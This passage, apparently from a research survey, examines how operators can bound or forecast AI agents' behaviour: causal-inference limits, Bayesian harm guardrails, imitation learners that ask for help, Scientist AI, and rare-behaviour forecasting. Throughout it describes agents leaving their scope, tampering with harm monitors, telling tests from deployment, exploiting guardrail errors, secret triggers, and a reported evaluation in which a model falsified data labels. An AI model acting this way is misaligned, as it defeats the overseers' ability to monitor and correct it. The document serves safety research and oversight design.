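Neither probability can exceed the share of observations in which z held. If the agent's decision doesn't affect z, this share must therefore be more than half.

Suppose the operator plans to end supervision, and the agent's utility is 1 if the reviewer accepts its work. If 40% of the observed episodes were unsupervised, the operator cannot rule out that the agent will leave its scope, whatever the data. At 60%, the operator can rule this out only if the success rate in the unsupervised episodes was over 67 percentage points higher for staying within scope than for leaving it. At 90%, a difference of just over 11 points is enough, but the agent has by then already worked unsupervised most of the time.

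A forecast for one type of task requires even more. When unsupervised payment tasks make up 5% of the observations, the condition can hold only if more than 95% of all episodes were unsupervised.

### Two models of the same treatments

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, but the observer can't tell which type a patient is. The operator wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows whether each type recovers under treatments 0 and 1, first in the training environment and then, with blood pressure fixed, according to two possible internal models.

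| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Recovery in training (0 / 1) | Pressure fixed, first model (0 / 1) | Pressure fixed, second model (0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| B | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| C | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| D | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| E | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Recovery rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

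Both models match the training data exactly, and under both the system prefers treatment 1 in training. When blood pressure is fixed at 1, the system still prefers treatment 1 under the first model, by 60 percentage points, but prefers treatment 0 under the second, by 40. The models give the same predictions for types A and D, whose blood pressure was already 1, but different predictions for the other 60% of patients, whom nobody has observed at that blood pressure.

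The *preference gap* is the difference in expected utility between two decisions under the agent's model. Treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 can be as low as −0.4, its value in the second model. Treatment 0's advantage over treatment 1 can be as low as −0.8, which happens if all the unobserved patients would recover under treatment 1 and none would under treatment 0. Both minimums are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The data still narrow the range of possible gaps, because without data both minimums would be −1.

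Medical research on the second drug wouldn't be enough to predict the system's choice either. Even if the research showed that the first model describes real patients correctly, the system could still have learned the second model, which is equally accurate in the training environment. It would then choose the worse treatment.

### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

The theorem already assumes unlimited data. If the observer saw another million patients from the training environment, about 60% of them would still have a blood pressure of 0, and their recovery at a blood pressure of 1 would still be unknown. With a limited sample, the observer also has to estimate the probabilities, and Bellot and colleagues don't quantify the error this adds.

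An experiment with language-model agents found a limit that may have a similar cause. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) gave agents fixed belief systems and motivations, and trained neural networks to infer them from the agents' decisions. Accuracy on belief systems levelled off at 24%, and a network with 5.55 million parameters did worse than one with 1.79 million. The paper notes that an agent may help another out of altruism, in expectation of a return, or to build a coalition. These motives can produce the same decision in one situation and different decisions in another. The plateau suggests that larger networks alone won't raise accuracy, though it doesn't prove that the data lack the necessary information.

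A causal assumption can make a system's decisions easier to predict when additional data can't. Suppose no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery. Patients with a blood pressure of 1 are then representative of everyone at that pressure. Among them, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, so the system would choose treatment 1, even though these patients make up only 40% of the data. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds improve even under the weaker assumption that an observed variable accounts for the hidden influences. But the system's internal model must also satisfy the assumption, so they suggest telling the system about it to let it update its model.

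If the system learns only that the process behind blood pressure has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the data. Bellot and colleagues also consider a move from young patients to older ones, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1. If the system knows this figure but not the cause of the difference, their lower bounds on each treatment's advantage for patients with that blood pressure are −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0. These bounds may be looser than necessary, so an agent could be predictable even when this theorem doesn't show that it is.

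### Imperfect beliefs and different goals

Real agents are at best approximately grounded, so Bellot and colleagues allow the agent's probabilities to differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1. By sampling nearby distributions, they find minimum preference gaps of −0.55 and −0.88, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 before. Random samples rarely reach the worst case, so these estimates are slightly higher than the exact minimums of −0.6 and −0.9.

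An agent may also have learned to pursue something other than the utility its developer measures. For example, if the agent has its own measure of health, and at least 90% of the patients who recover count as healthy by that measure, the paper's lower bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. Bellot and colleagues conclude that useful bounds are possible if the two goals are closely enough related.

This assumption can never rule out a decision, however, because the lower bound is 0.9 times a probability, minus 1, which is always negative. The assumption covers only patients who recover, so the system might also count every other patient as healthy, and then it would have no reason to avoid the worse treatment. If the system also counted at least 90% of the patients who don't recover as unhealthy, the observer could sometimes rule out a treatment, but only if z held in more than 56% of the data. Similarly,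 the operator would need to know how the agent values the episodes that the reviewer rejects, as well as those the reviewer accepts.

### Perceived harm and fairness

The same method gives bounds on what an agent believes about the harm its decisions cause. Bellot and colleagues define the harm of a decision, relative to a default, as the probability that the default would have succeeded where the decision fails. Since no patient receives both treatments, the data never show this directly. If the default succeeds with probability a and the decision with probability b, standard probability bounds place the harm between

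max(0, a − b) and min(a, 1 − b).

In the training environment, the harm of giving treatment 0 instead of treatment 1 is therefore between 20% and 60%. The formula printed in the paper instead bounds the probability that both treatments would work. If both always worked, that formula would give a harm of 1, but the harm by the paper's definition would be 0. The paper's conclusion that perceived harm can be approximately inferred from behaviour is still correct.

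Perceived fairness is much harder to infer. In Bellot and colleagues' definition, an agent regards a decision as fair to a person if it expects that the utility would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. If the decision succeeds for 70% of the person's group, the expected difference in utility can be anywhere from −0.7 to +0.3. This range always includes zero and always has a width of 1, so one can never tell from behaviour that the agent regards its decision as unfair, or even as nearly fair. A narrower definition, which compares the groups while holding all other variables fixed, allows some inference from behaviour.

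### Testing the agent in several environments

Interventions provide information that passive observation can't. A second theorem by Bellot and colleagues covers agents grounded in several environments, where an experimenter has fixed some of the variables in each. Its bounds are at least as tight as those from the original environment alone.

Suppose the operator wants to both remove supervision and allow network access. In the log, the agent was unsupervised in 70% of episodes and had network access in 70%, independently, so both conditions held in 49%. That is too few to rule anything out. If the operator also runs the agent in an environment where network access is always on, both conditions hold in 70% of those episodes. A difference in success of more than 43 percentage points between staying within scope and leaving it is then enough to determine which the agent prefers. If the operator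 tests the agent under exactly the intended conditions, and the agent learns their effects correctly, its preference is determined whatever the size of the difference.

An agent's choices can also reveal its beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments and whose utility function the observer knows. The observer could offer a third treatment with a known success rate and raise that rate until the agent switches to it. The rate at the switch equals the success rate the agent expects from its previous choice. The paper also presents a more general theorem: if an agent chooses optimally after every relevant intervention, its choices identify the causal graph and joint distribution of all the variables that influence utility.

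*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. The better the agent performs, the more accurate the model must be. The paper assumes that the agent sees the full state of a finite environment and acts without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond these assumptions.

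This result doesn't contradict Bellot and colleagues, because it requires the observer to query the agent on many goals instead of watching it pursue one. The extracted model is also less than an operator needs. It describes how actions lead from one state to the next in the existing environment, and several causal models may fit it but make different predictions about what happens if a rule changes. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if the agent is not competent at the whole range of reachable goals, a wrong model can explain its policy equally well. It identifies rare transitions and bottleneck states, through which many paths must pass, as the main difficulty. A violation that does irreversible damage may well involve such a rare transition.

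Tests give direct evidence only if the agent can't distinguish them from deployment. If it can, whether it is in a real deployment is another variable, and this variable has the same value in every test. The share of observations with the new value is then zero in the condition for ruling out a decision, and both minimum preference gaps are −1. An operator can still assume that the agent ignores this variable, but the test results can't confirm that assumption.

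### Asking the agent or reading its internals

An operator could ask a language model what it would do after an intervention. Bellot and colleagues exclude such answers from their analysis and note that an agent's statements may not match its later decisions. Training on correct answers doesn't remove the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an AI system that learns to answer questions about the weather from a station's reports. During deployment, the system learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". While the gauge worked, reporting the actual wind and reporting the gauge's reading gave the same answers, so the training answers alone don't determine which one the system will report now.

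An observer with access to a network's internal activations doesn't have to rely on its answers. In Bellot and colleagues' framework, an observer who could read the internal model completely would have no uncertainty left, because they could calculate the best decision in any new environment. Current methods recover much less. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, over 200 runs through a grid world with a key and a door. The researchers could tell with 100% accuracy whether the model had the key and whether the door was open from its activations before it began to reason. After the reasoning, accuracy fell to about 89%.

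The model's decisions were much harder to predict than its beliefs. The researchers also inferred which states the model preferred, and used these preferences to predict its next action. Their predictions were right 29% of the time before the model's reasoning and 45% after it. Part of the error is unavoidable, because the model chose its words partly at random. In three cases that the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved towards the wall anyway.

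### Agents that don't maximise utility

Those moves contradict the assumption that an agent makes the best decision under its model. Bellot and colleagues relax this assumption by supposing that the agent reliably avoids a decision only if an alternative is better by more than a margin λ. With λ at 0.2 and 90% of the observed episodes unsupervised, the difference in success that the operator needs to rule out a decision rises from 11 to 33 percentage points. With the same margin and 60% unsupervised, no difference is large enough. If the margin were wide enough to allow for walking into a visible wall, the operator could rule out very few decisions.

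Other agents don't fit the framework even approximately. Bellot and colleagues mention systems trained never to take actions that count as harmful, whatever their expected utility. If such an agent would gain utility by leaving its scope, the theorem could rule out staying, even though the agent would stay. The framework also excludes feedback loops, so it doesn't cover an agent whose behaviour and forecasts keep influencing each other.

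An agent that doesn't optimise can still be easy to predict. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps a room at its set temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. If someone swaps the wires for heating and cooling, the thermostat will turn on the cooling in a cold room. An observer who knows its rule can predict this, while one who treats it as an optimiser with correct beliefs about the new wiring would expect it to adapt. But an observer who has only a log from the original wiring can't tell whether the device is a thermostat or an agent that would adapt.

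### Possible models and probable ones

A decision isn't likely just because it can't be ruled out. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticises an argument by Krakovna and Kramar that treats all the goals consistent with an agent's training as equally probable in a novel situation. In the paper's example, someone comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. Almost everyone would walk away, because their experience with other people's property carries over. Counting the other options, such as stealing the snake or scaring children with it, doesn't make walking away less likely. The paper argues that artificial agents can generalise from similar situations in the same way.

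Bellot and colleagues' bounds assign no probabilities to the models, not even equal ones. An operator who wants to know how likely a violation is must add them, for instance by using a mixture over possible internal models. But every observation in the training environment is equally probable under both medical models, so data from that environment can't change their relative weights. A forecaster who starts with 90% on the first model and 10% on the second will forecast a 90% chance that the system chooses treatment 1 for patients on the second drug, and the forecast will still be 90% after a million more patients without the drug.

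## Bayesian upper bounds on the probability of harm

That 90% comes entirely from the starting weights. An operator who doesn't trust them can ask for an upper limit on the risk instead of a single forecast. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that calculates such a limit while an agent is running. A *hypothesis* here is a candidate environment that also assigns a probability of harm to every action the agent might take. Before each action, the guardrail finds the highest probability of harm that any plausible hypothesis assigns to that action, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

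Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can overrule that expert. The committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm can't be lower than the correct one, but relying on it lets any far-fetched theory block an action. The method therefore needs a rule to exclude hypotheses while keeping the true one.

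### When observations are independent

Suppose the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, no two hypotheses describe the same distribution, and the true hypothesis has positive prior weight. Its posterior weight then tends to one. To estimate the risk, the guardrail can use the probability of harm given by the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. Once the true hypothesis permanently has the largest posterior weight, a rival can have a larger product only if it gives a higher probability of harm, so the guardrail never underestimates the risk from then on.

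The theorem doesn't specify when this begins. Suppose the agent leaves its scope in 1/4 of episodes, but the prior gives the correct, careless hypothesis a weight of only 2^(−20) and the careful one the rest. Each episode shifts the balance towards the careless hypothesis by 0.26 bits on average, so its product becomes the larger one after about 70 episodes. Until then, the supposed upper bound is 6.25%, a quarter of the true risk.

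The result also needs realizability. If an agent leaves its scope in half of its episodes and the only hypotheses are rates of 40% and 60%, almost all the posterior weight moves back and forth between them forever.

### How the true hypothesis keeps its weight

An agent that learns, changes or reacts to its operator doesn't produce independent observations, so the true hypothesis may never become the most probable one. Suppose the true hypothesis assigns a 1% chance to a violation in the first episode, a rival assigns 100%, and the two make the same predictions about every later observation. If the violation occurs, the odds of the true hypothesis against the rival fall by a factor of 100, and later observations don't change them. The two hypotheses may still assign different probabilities of harm to an action that the agent hasn't yet taken.

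Such a loss is improbable, and the second result depends on this. Bengio and colleagues follow the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's weight. In the earlier mixture of a careful agent (7/8) and a careless one (1/8), suppose the agent is in fact careful. The reciprocal starts at 8/7. A violation raises it to 11/7 and a clean episode lowers it to 39/35. Its expected value after one episode is

1/16 · 11/7 + 15/16 · 39/35 = 8/7,

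which is exactly where it started. In general, an outcome z multiplies the reciprocal by ξ(z)/μ(z), the mixture's probability for z divided by the true one. Averaging these factors with the true probabilities gives the sum of ξ(z) over the possible outcomes, which is at most 1.

The reciprocal therefore never rises on average. Ville's inequality, which also limits the false alarms of a betting test, gives it at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. So with probability at least 99%, the true hypothesis always keeps at least 1/100 of its prior weight. For a prior weight w and any failure rate δ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action:

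true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among hypotheses with weight at least δw.

Bengio and colleagues use a slightly larger set of hypotheses, which is never empty, but their proof also covers this simpler one. The environment may change in any way that the true hypothesis describes. The operator still has to choose the cut-off without knowing w.

### The price of a valid limit

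If w is 2^(−20) and δ is 0.01, the cut-off is about 10^(−8). Up to about 100 million hypotheses can be above it at once, and the upper bound is high if even one of them assigns a high probability to harm.

Just before the agent's first violation at episode 1,000, the hypothesis that predicts a violation at that episode has a weight of only about 10^(−5) in Solomonoff's mixture. That is still far above the cut-off, so the upper limit is 100% and the operator supervises in time. But there is a similar hypothesis for every other episode, and ignoring constants, their weights stay above the cut-off until about episode 300,000. The operator would have to supervise every episode until then, even if the agent never left its scope, so the forecast would save no supervision during that period.

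A second version of the limit is easier to compute but even more cautious. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, then divides the largest product by δw. With the same numbers, this limit is below 10% only if every hypothesis that predicts harm with certainty has a weight of less than one in a billion.

The caution is more useful when records of harm may be wrong. Suppose one hypothesis predicts actual harm and another predicts what the monitoring system will record as harm. While the monitor works, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so an averaged forecast depends on the prior, as with the two medical models. With a low enough cut-off, both very probably stay in the set, so the guardrail doesn't have to determine which is right. If the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering with the monitor as harmful, the guardrail can block the first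 attempt. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence against that hypothesis.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Each of the ten options has a visible string of ten random bits. An option's average reward is the number of places where both its string and a single hidden ten-bit string have a 1, and each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a set threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Episodes last at most 25 rounds. The agent favours options with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety.

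The 1,024 possible hidden strings start with equal weight. Over 10,000 episodes, the researchers compared guardrails based on the two limits with one that used the mixture's average forecast and one that had access to the hidden string. Even the guardrail with access to the string let many explosions happen when the threshold allowed a risk of up to 10% per choice. If every choice carried that risk, 93% of full-length episodes would end in an explosion. The guardrail that used the average forecast prevented all explosions at strict thresholds but often failed to prevent them at looser ones.

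The performance of the guardrail designed for dependent data depended mainly on the cut-off. With a very low cut-off, it rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a cut-off near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the average forecast, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail designed for independent data was about as cautious as the dependent-data guardrail with a very low cut-off, although the game violates its assumptions.

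A calculation from the game's rules explains the rejections. A 99% guarantee requires a cut-off below about 0.00001, and all 1,024 hypotheses start well above that, including the hypothesis that all ten hidden bits are 1. The explosion threshold is about 4.1, so under this hypothesis any option with three or more visible 1s has at least a 13% risk. With a 10% limit, the guardrail would reject all ten options before the first round in about 57% of episodes.

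At cut-offs above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing in this game. The limit still exceeded the true risk in most cases because of the safer options, but for options with a true risk of 50%, a high cut-off usually produced an underestimate. The experiment therefore supports the theorem but doesn't show that a guardrail covered by the guarantee can be useful.

### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

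A very cautious method is more practical if a person can decide the doubtful cases. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design a program that imitates a demonstrator, such as a person who performs the agent's task safely. The program keeps a mixture over models of the demonstrator and updates it only on actions the demonstrator chose. At each step, it selects the leading models and gives every action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator to act.

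Suppose one leading model gives a 90% chance of staying within scope and a 10% chance of leaving it, and another gives 70% and 30%. The program uses the lower probability for each action, so it stays with probability 70%, leaves with probability 10%, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining 20%. If the true model is among the leading ones, the program is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be to take it.

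The true model stays among the leading ones for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where α is the cut-off. Cohen and colleagues also prove that requests for help become rare. With A possible actions,

expected sum of cubed request probabilities ≤ A · (24/w + 12)/α³.

A finite sum of cubed request probabilities doesn't imply a finite number of requests. If the chance of a request at step t is 1/√t, the cubes sum to less than 3, but the program makes about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. The bound is also very large, about 6 × 10³¹ with two actions, w = 2^(−20) and α = w/100.

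In practice the program may need far less help than the theorem's limit allows. In Cohen and colleagues' toy example, the program recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency and considers about half a million possible models of the human adviser. A client quits once the recommendations clearly fail to match the expected pattern. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, with about 12,000 client requests in each, the program asked the adviser for help 487 times on average and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

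Another theorem limits the probability of disasters. If an event is sufficiently improbable when the demonstrator acts throughout, it is also improbable when the program acts. As the event's probability under the demonstrator tends to zero, its probability under the program does too, but extremely slowly. Over 1,000 steps with the same w and α as before, the theorem gives a useful bound only if the probability under the demonstrator has more than a trillion zeros after the decimal point. The theorem also requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, which excludes an opponent that waits to act until the demonstrator is absent.

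Cohen and colleagues name realizability and the choice of α as the main weaknesses. They suggest starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every decision. This quickly raises the true model's weight if many rivals make different predictions early on, but it cannot distinguish the true model from a rival that makes the same predictions throughout the period.

### Hypotheses that wait for a decisive moment

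The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a universal prior may contain many such rivals. A short program can simulate an entire world, and some of these worlds may produce intelligent beings who realise that someone elsewhere is using a universal prior to make important decisions. These beings could make their world's output match the data until a decisive moment and then differ in a way that serves their aims. Christiano argued that such a program might even be shorter than a correct one, because a correct program has to specify where in the real world the data come from, while the beings can choose data that matter to someone's decisions.

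Solomonoff's theorem doesn't rule this out. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^(−20) and a malign one has 2^(−15). As long as they make the same predictions, the data leave the ratio of their weights at 1 to 32. If the true hypothesis then predicts certain harm and the malign one predicts none, their mixture gives a 3% risk of harm, and the operator lets the agent work unsupervised. The error adds about 5 bits to the mixture's log loss, well within its 20-bit limit.

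The consensus rule is one reply to Christiano. The true hypothesis is very probably still above the cut-off, so its prediction raises the upper bound on the probability of harm to 100%, however much weight the malign hypothesis has. An imitator would ask for help because the leading models disagree. A malign hypothesis can then cause only false alarms and needless requests for help.

In the imitation setting, the demonstrator's answer is new evidence that lowers the weight of a model that predicted something else. But a guardrail that rejects an action may never learn whether the action would have caused harm, so a false hypothesis that predicts harm can block the same action indefinitely. An operator under pressure to get work done might then raise the cut-off, which weakens the guarantee.

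Another reply is to penalise slow programs. If simulating a world takes 10⁴⁰ steps, the variant speed prior reduces the weight of the program that simulates it by about 133 bits. This makes Christiano's original story much less plausible for predictors with limited computing time. But a fast program could contain a goal-directed reasoner without simulating the world that produced it, and so avoid most of the penalty. Nobody knows whether such programs would have more or less weight than an honest description of a deployed agent, or by how much.

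### Replacing the posterior with a network

Calculating an exact posterior over a rich class of hypotheses takes too much computation, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate it. A very low cut-off makes this difficult. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 10^(−8) predicts certain harm, but the network leaves it out and forecasts a 0.1% probability of harm. This omission adds at most about 10^(−7) bits to the approximation gap, so training does very little to make the network represent the hypothesis.

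A network that outputs an average forecast also doesn't show the most alarming plausible forecast, so the guardrail would have to search for it before every action. Bengio and colleagues list this search among their open problems, along with correcting approximation errors and limiting excessive caution. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 1,000, an agent that submits 1,000 independent harmful proposals has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

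A developer could train several networks from different random starting points and treat them as the leading hypotheses. But networks trained on the same data in the same way often make the same mistakes. The persistence theorem shows that an exact posterior very likely keeps the true hypothesis in the set, but no similar theorem covers a set of trained networks. If the networks all make the same mistake in an unfamiliar situation, they will agree with each other and won't trigger an alarm.

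Alternatively, a developer could train one network on many artificial environments and reward it for abstaining when it is uncertain. If the real environment is like another random draw from the same source, tests can measure the risk. After 3,000 independent test runs without a dangerous error, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. As with tests of an agent, this reasoning fails if the network can recognise deployment, for example from the date of a news report. Purely artificial data contain no such clues, but a network that forecasts AI agents probably has to read real text. The real environment is then no longer a draw from the training source, so realizability fails again.

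### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI programme aims to build a predictor that estimates probabilities without having goals of its own, partly so that it can serve as a guardrail for other systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictor's design and presents a theorem about its safety. The predictor estimates the posterior probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Its training data separate facts, such as measurements, from claims. A web page supports only the statement that its author made a certain claim. This separation is meant to stop the predictor from imitating what people say, including their deceptions. The training must also never reward a forecast for its effects on the world.

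The guardrail in this design compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it. These probabilities are averages over hypotheses, so the 2024 theorem about the worst plausible hypothesis doesn't cover the guardrail. Suppose the risk is 0.1% without the answer, and a hypothesis with 0.1% of the weight predicts certain harm from releasing it. The average risk rises only to about 0.2%, while the worst-case rule would give 100%.

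The 2026 theorem concerns what training is likely to produce. It calls a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its answers raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount over the whole deployment. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C the largest factor by which training increases that share at any given loss. Then

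probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

The proof sorts the predictors by loss, applies the limit C · R within each group and averages over the groups. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that C should be small because training has no signal that favours harmful consequences, and that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors.

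Bengio and colleagues consider a chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each. If each error had an independent 1% chance, all 10,000 would occur together with probability 10^(−20,000). The theorem doesn't assume independence, which is doubtful for a neural network. One false rule about vulnerable users could cause all 10,000 errors, and their joint probability would then be the probability of learning that rule. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the training loss.

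The theorem does not cover harm from uncoordinated honest mistakes, such as one wrong forecast in the only episode that matters. It also measures danger by the ideal posterior, which may be wrong about the world. The design assumes that whatever produces future events has already operated in the past, an assumption that a new kind of software update could violate. Even a perfect predictor needs a further condition, because small risks can accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects add up, the odds of harm rise by a factor of about 22,000.

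When forecasts influence events, the system may also have to choose among several valid ones. The design calls for a forecast that still matches the predictor's estimate after its release. If an agent leaves its scope with probability 80% after a forecast above 50% and with probability 20% otherwise, both 80% and 20% qualify. The Scientist AI system would choose between them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the safer outcome. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes reporting a set of values instead, which avoids the choice. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists the influence of forecasts on events among its objections to predictors of this kind, and expresses doubt that a single such predictor would remain the only one. The 2026 theorem covers only one predictor and leaves the interaction of several to future work.

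Much of the design is still a specification. Bengio and colleagues state requirements for separating facts from claims but give no finished algorithm, and they do not determine how large the approximation error is. To test the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, they propose training many networks independently and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but a search that found none would not establish it.

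## How measured forecasts of AI behaviour have performed

A search that finds no failures still gives an upper limit on how common they are likely to be. If an agent fails with probability p in each of n independent runs, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This probability falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n runs without a failure, an operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With one failure in n runs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two, to about 6.3/n.

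OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an evaluation by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. In 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing, so its rate with those prompts is very probably below 0.015%. In 10,000 baseline runs, it falsified labels in 17, or 0.17%. An operator who applied the 0.015% limit to the same model with the baseline prompt would underestimate the rate by a factor of about eleven.

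The limit also allows many failures in a large deployment. After 20,000 clean runs, it allows about 150 failures in a million uses. If the failure rate is 3/n, the next n runs have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. The rule, like a coverage record, is also based only on the failures that somebody notices.

### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that some test runs without a failure come closer to failing than others. For each query, it measures the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour in question. This can be one in a million for a query that has never produced a harmful answer. The paper then estimates how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

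The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keeps the ten highest scores from the evaluation. It then fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 100,000 should reach. Extreme value theory, which studies maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions but not all.

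Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−4). The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the fit assumes it falls by another third with each further factor of ten. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Claude from 2024. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, whereas the method fits a line to the top ten.

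The line-fit forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. Underestimating the risk is the dangerous mistake for a developer, and the line fit did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions, like those used to make a model act as a sales or health assistant. They measured how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in multiple-choice questions under each set. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. But a forecast is most useful when the model has not yet favoured the misaligned action anywhere in the evaluation. In those cases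 the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the advantage shrank from 7 points to 4.

None of these experiments involved distribution shift, because the fitting and test queries came from the same generator and differed only in number, by a factor of at most about 1,000. Jones and colleagues state that they assume the query distribution stays the same, and they note that real attackers adapt their queries and that users put models to new uses.

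The line fit also assumes that the worst queries are more extreme versions of the bad ones already seen. A secret trigger violates this assumption. If one task in a million contains a phrase that always makes the agent leave its scope, a sample of 1,000 tasks has a 0.1% chance of including the phrase, and the scores of the other tasks contain no evidence of it.

Applying the method to agents would also take a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one particular piece of text directly from the model. An agent's violation can take many forms and come after hundreds of actions, so an operator would have to estimate its probability by running each task repeatedly. Detecting a violation that occurs once in 10,000 runs takes about 10,000 runs of the same task.

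### Forecasts for individual tasks

An operator deciding whether to supervise the next task needs a forecast for that task, not for the worst of 100,000. One possible source is the model itself. *Looking Inward* (2024) tested this by asking GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 70B to predict properties of the answers they would give to hypothetical questions. Before any special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, they did significantly better, including on datasets absent from the training, but they still predicted some properties poorly.

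This shows that self-prediction can carry over to new questions, at least for models of that generation and for short answers. Forecasting whether an agent will exceed its permissions several hours into a task is a very different problem. Correct answers in training also don't guarantee correct answers in deployment.

Another approach is to train a separate predictor, called an assessor. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes tasks by the abilities and knowledge they require. According to *Scales++* (2025), which adopts the method, GPT-4o rates every task from 0 to 5 on scales such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. The assessor uses these ratings to predict whether a given model will succeed. *General Scales* claims high predictive power for new tasks, including tasks from benchmarks that were not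 in the assessor's training data.

That does test distribution shift, but success on a task depends on ability. None of the scales that *Scales++* lists measures how strong an incentive a task gives an agent to exceed its permissions. An agent may be able to finish a task within its permissions and still exceed them because doing so is quicker.

Forecasts of ability can also extend to a new model if the forecaster has some of its results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's benchmark scores using only models released before it and a few of its own scores. For eight models from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-4.1, the median error was between 6 and 12 points with one known score, and between 0.5 and 4 points with ten.

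Such forecasts can fail badly when they are made without any results from the new model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A set-up error gave the Astra models more access than AISI had intended, so the test may have been easier than planned. Even so, Sol's failures were no indication that a successor would succeed so often, at a rate very probably above 77%.

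### Replaying old conversations with a new model

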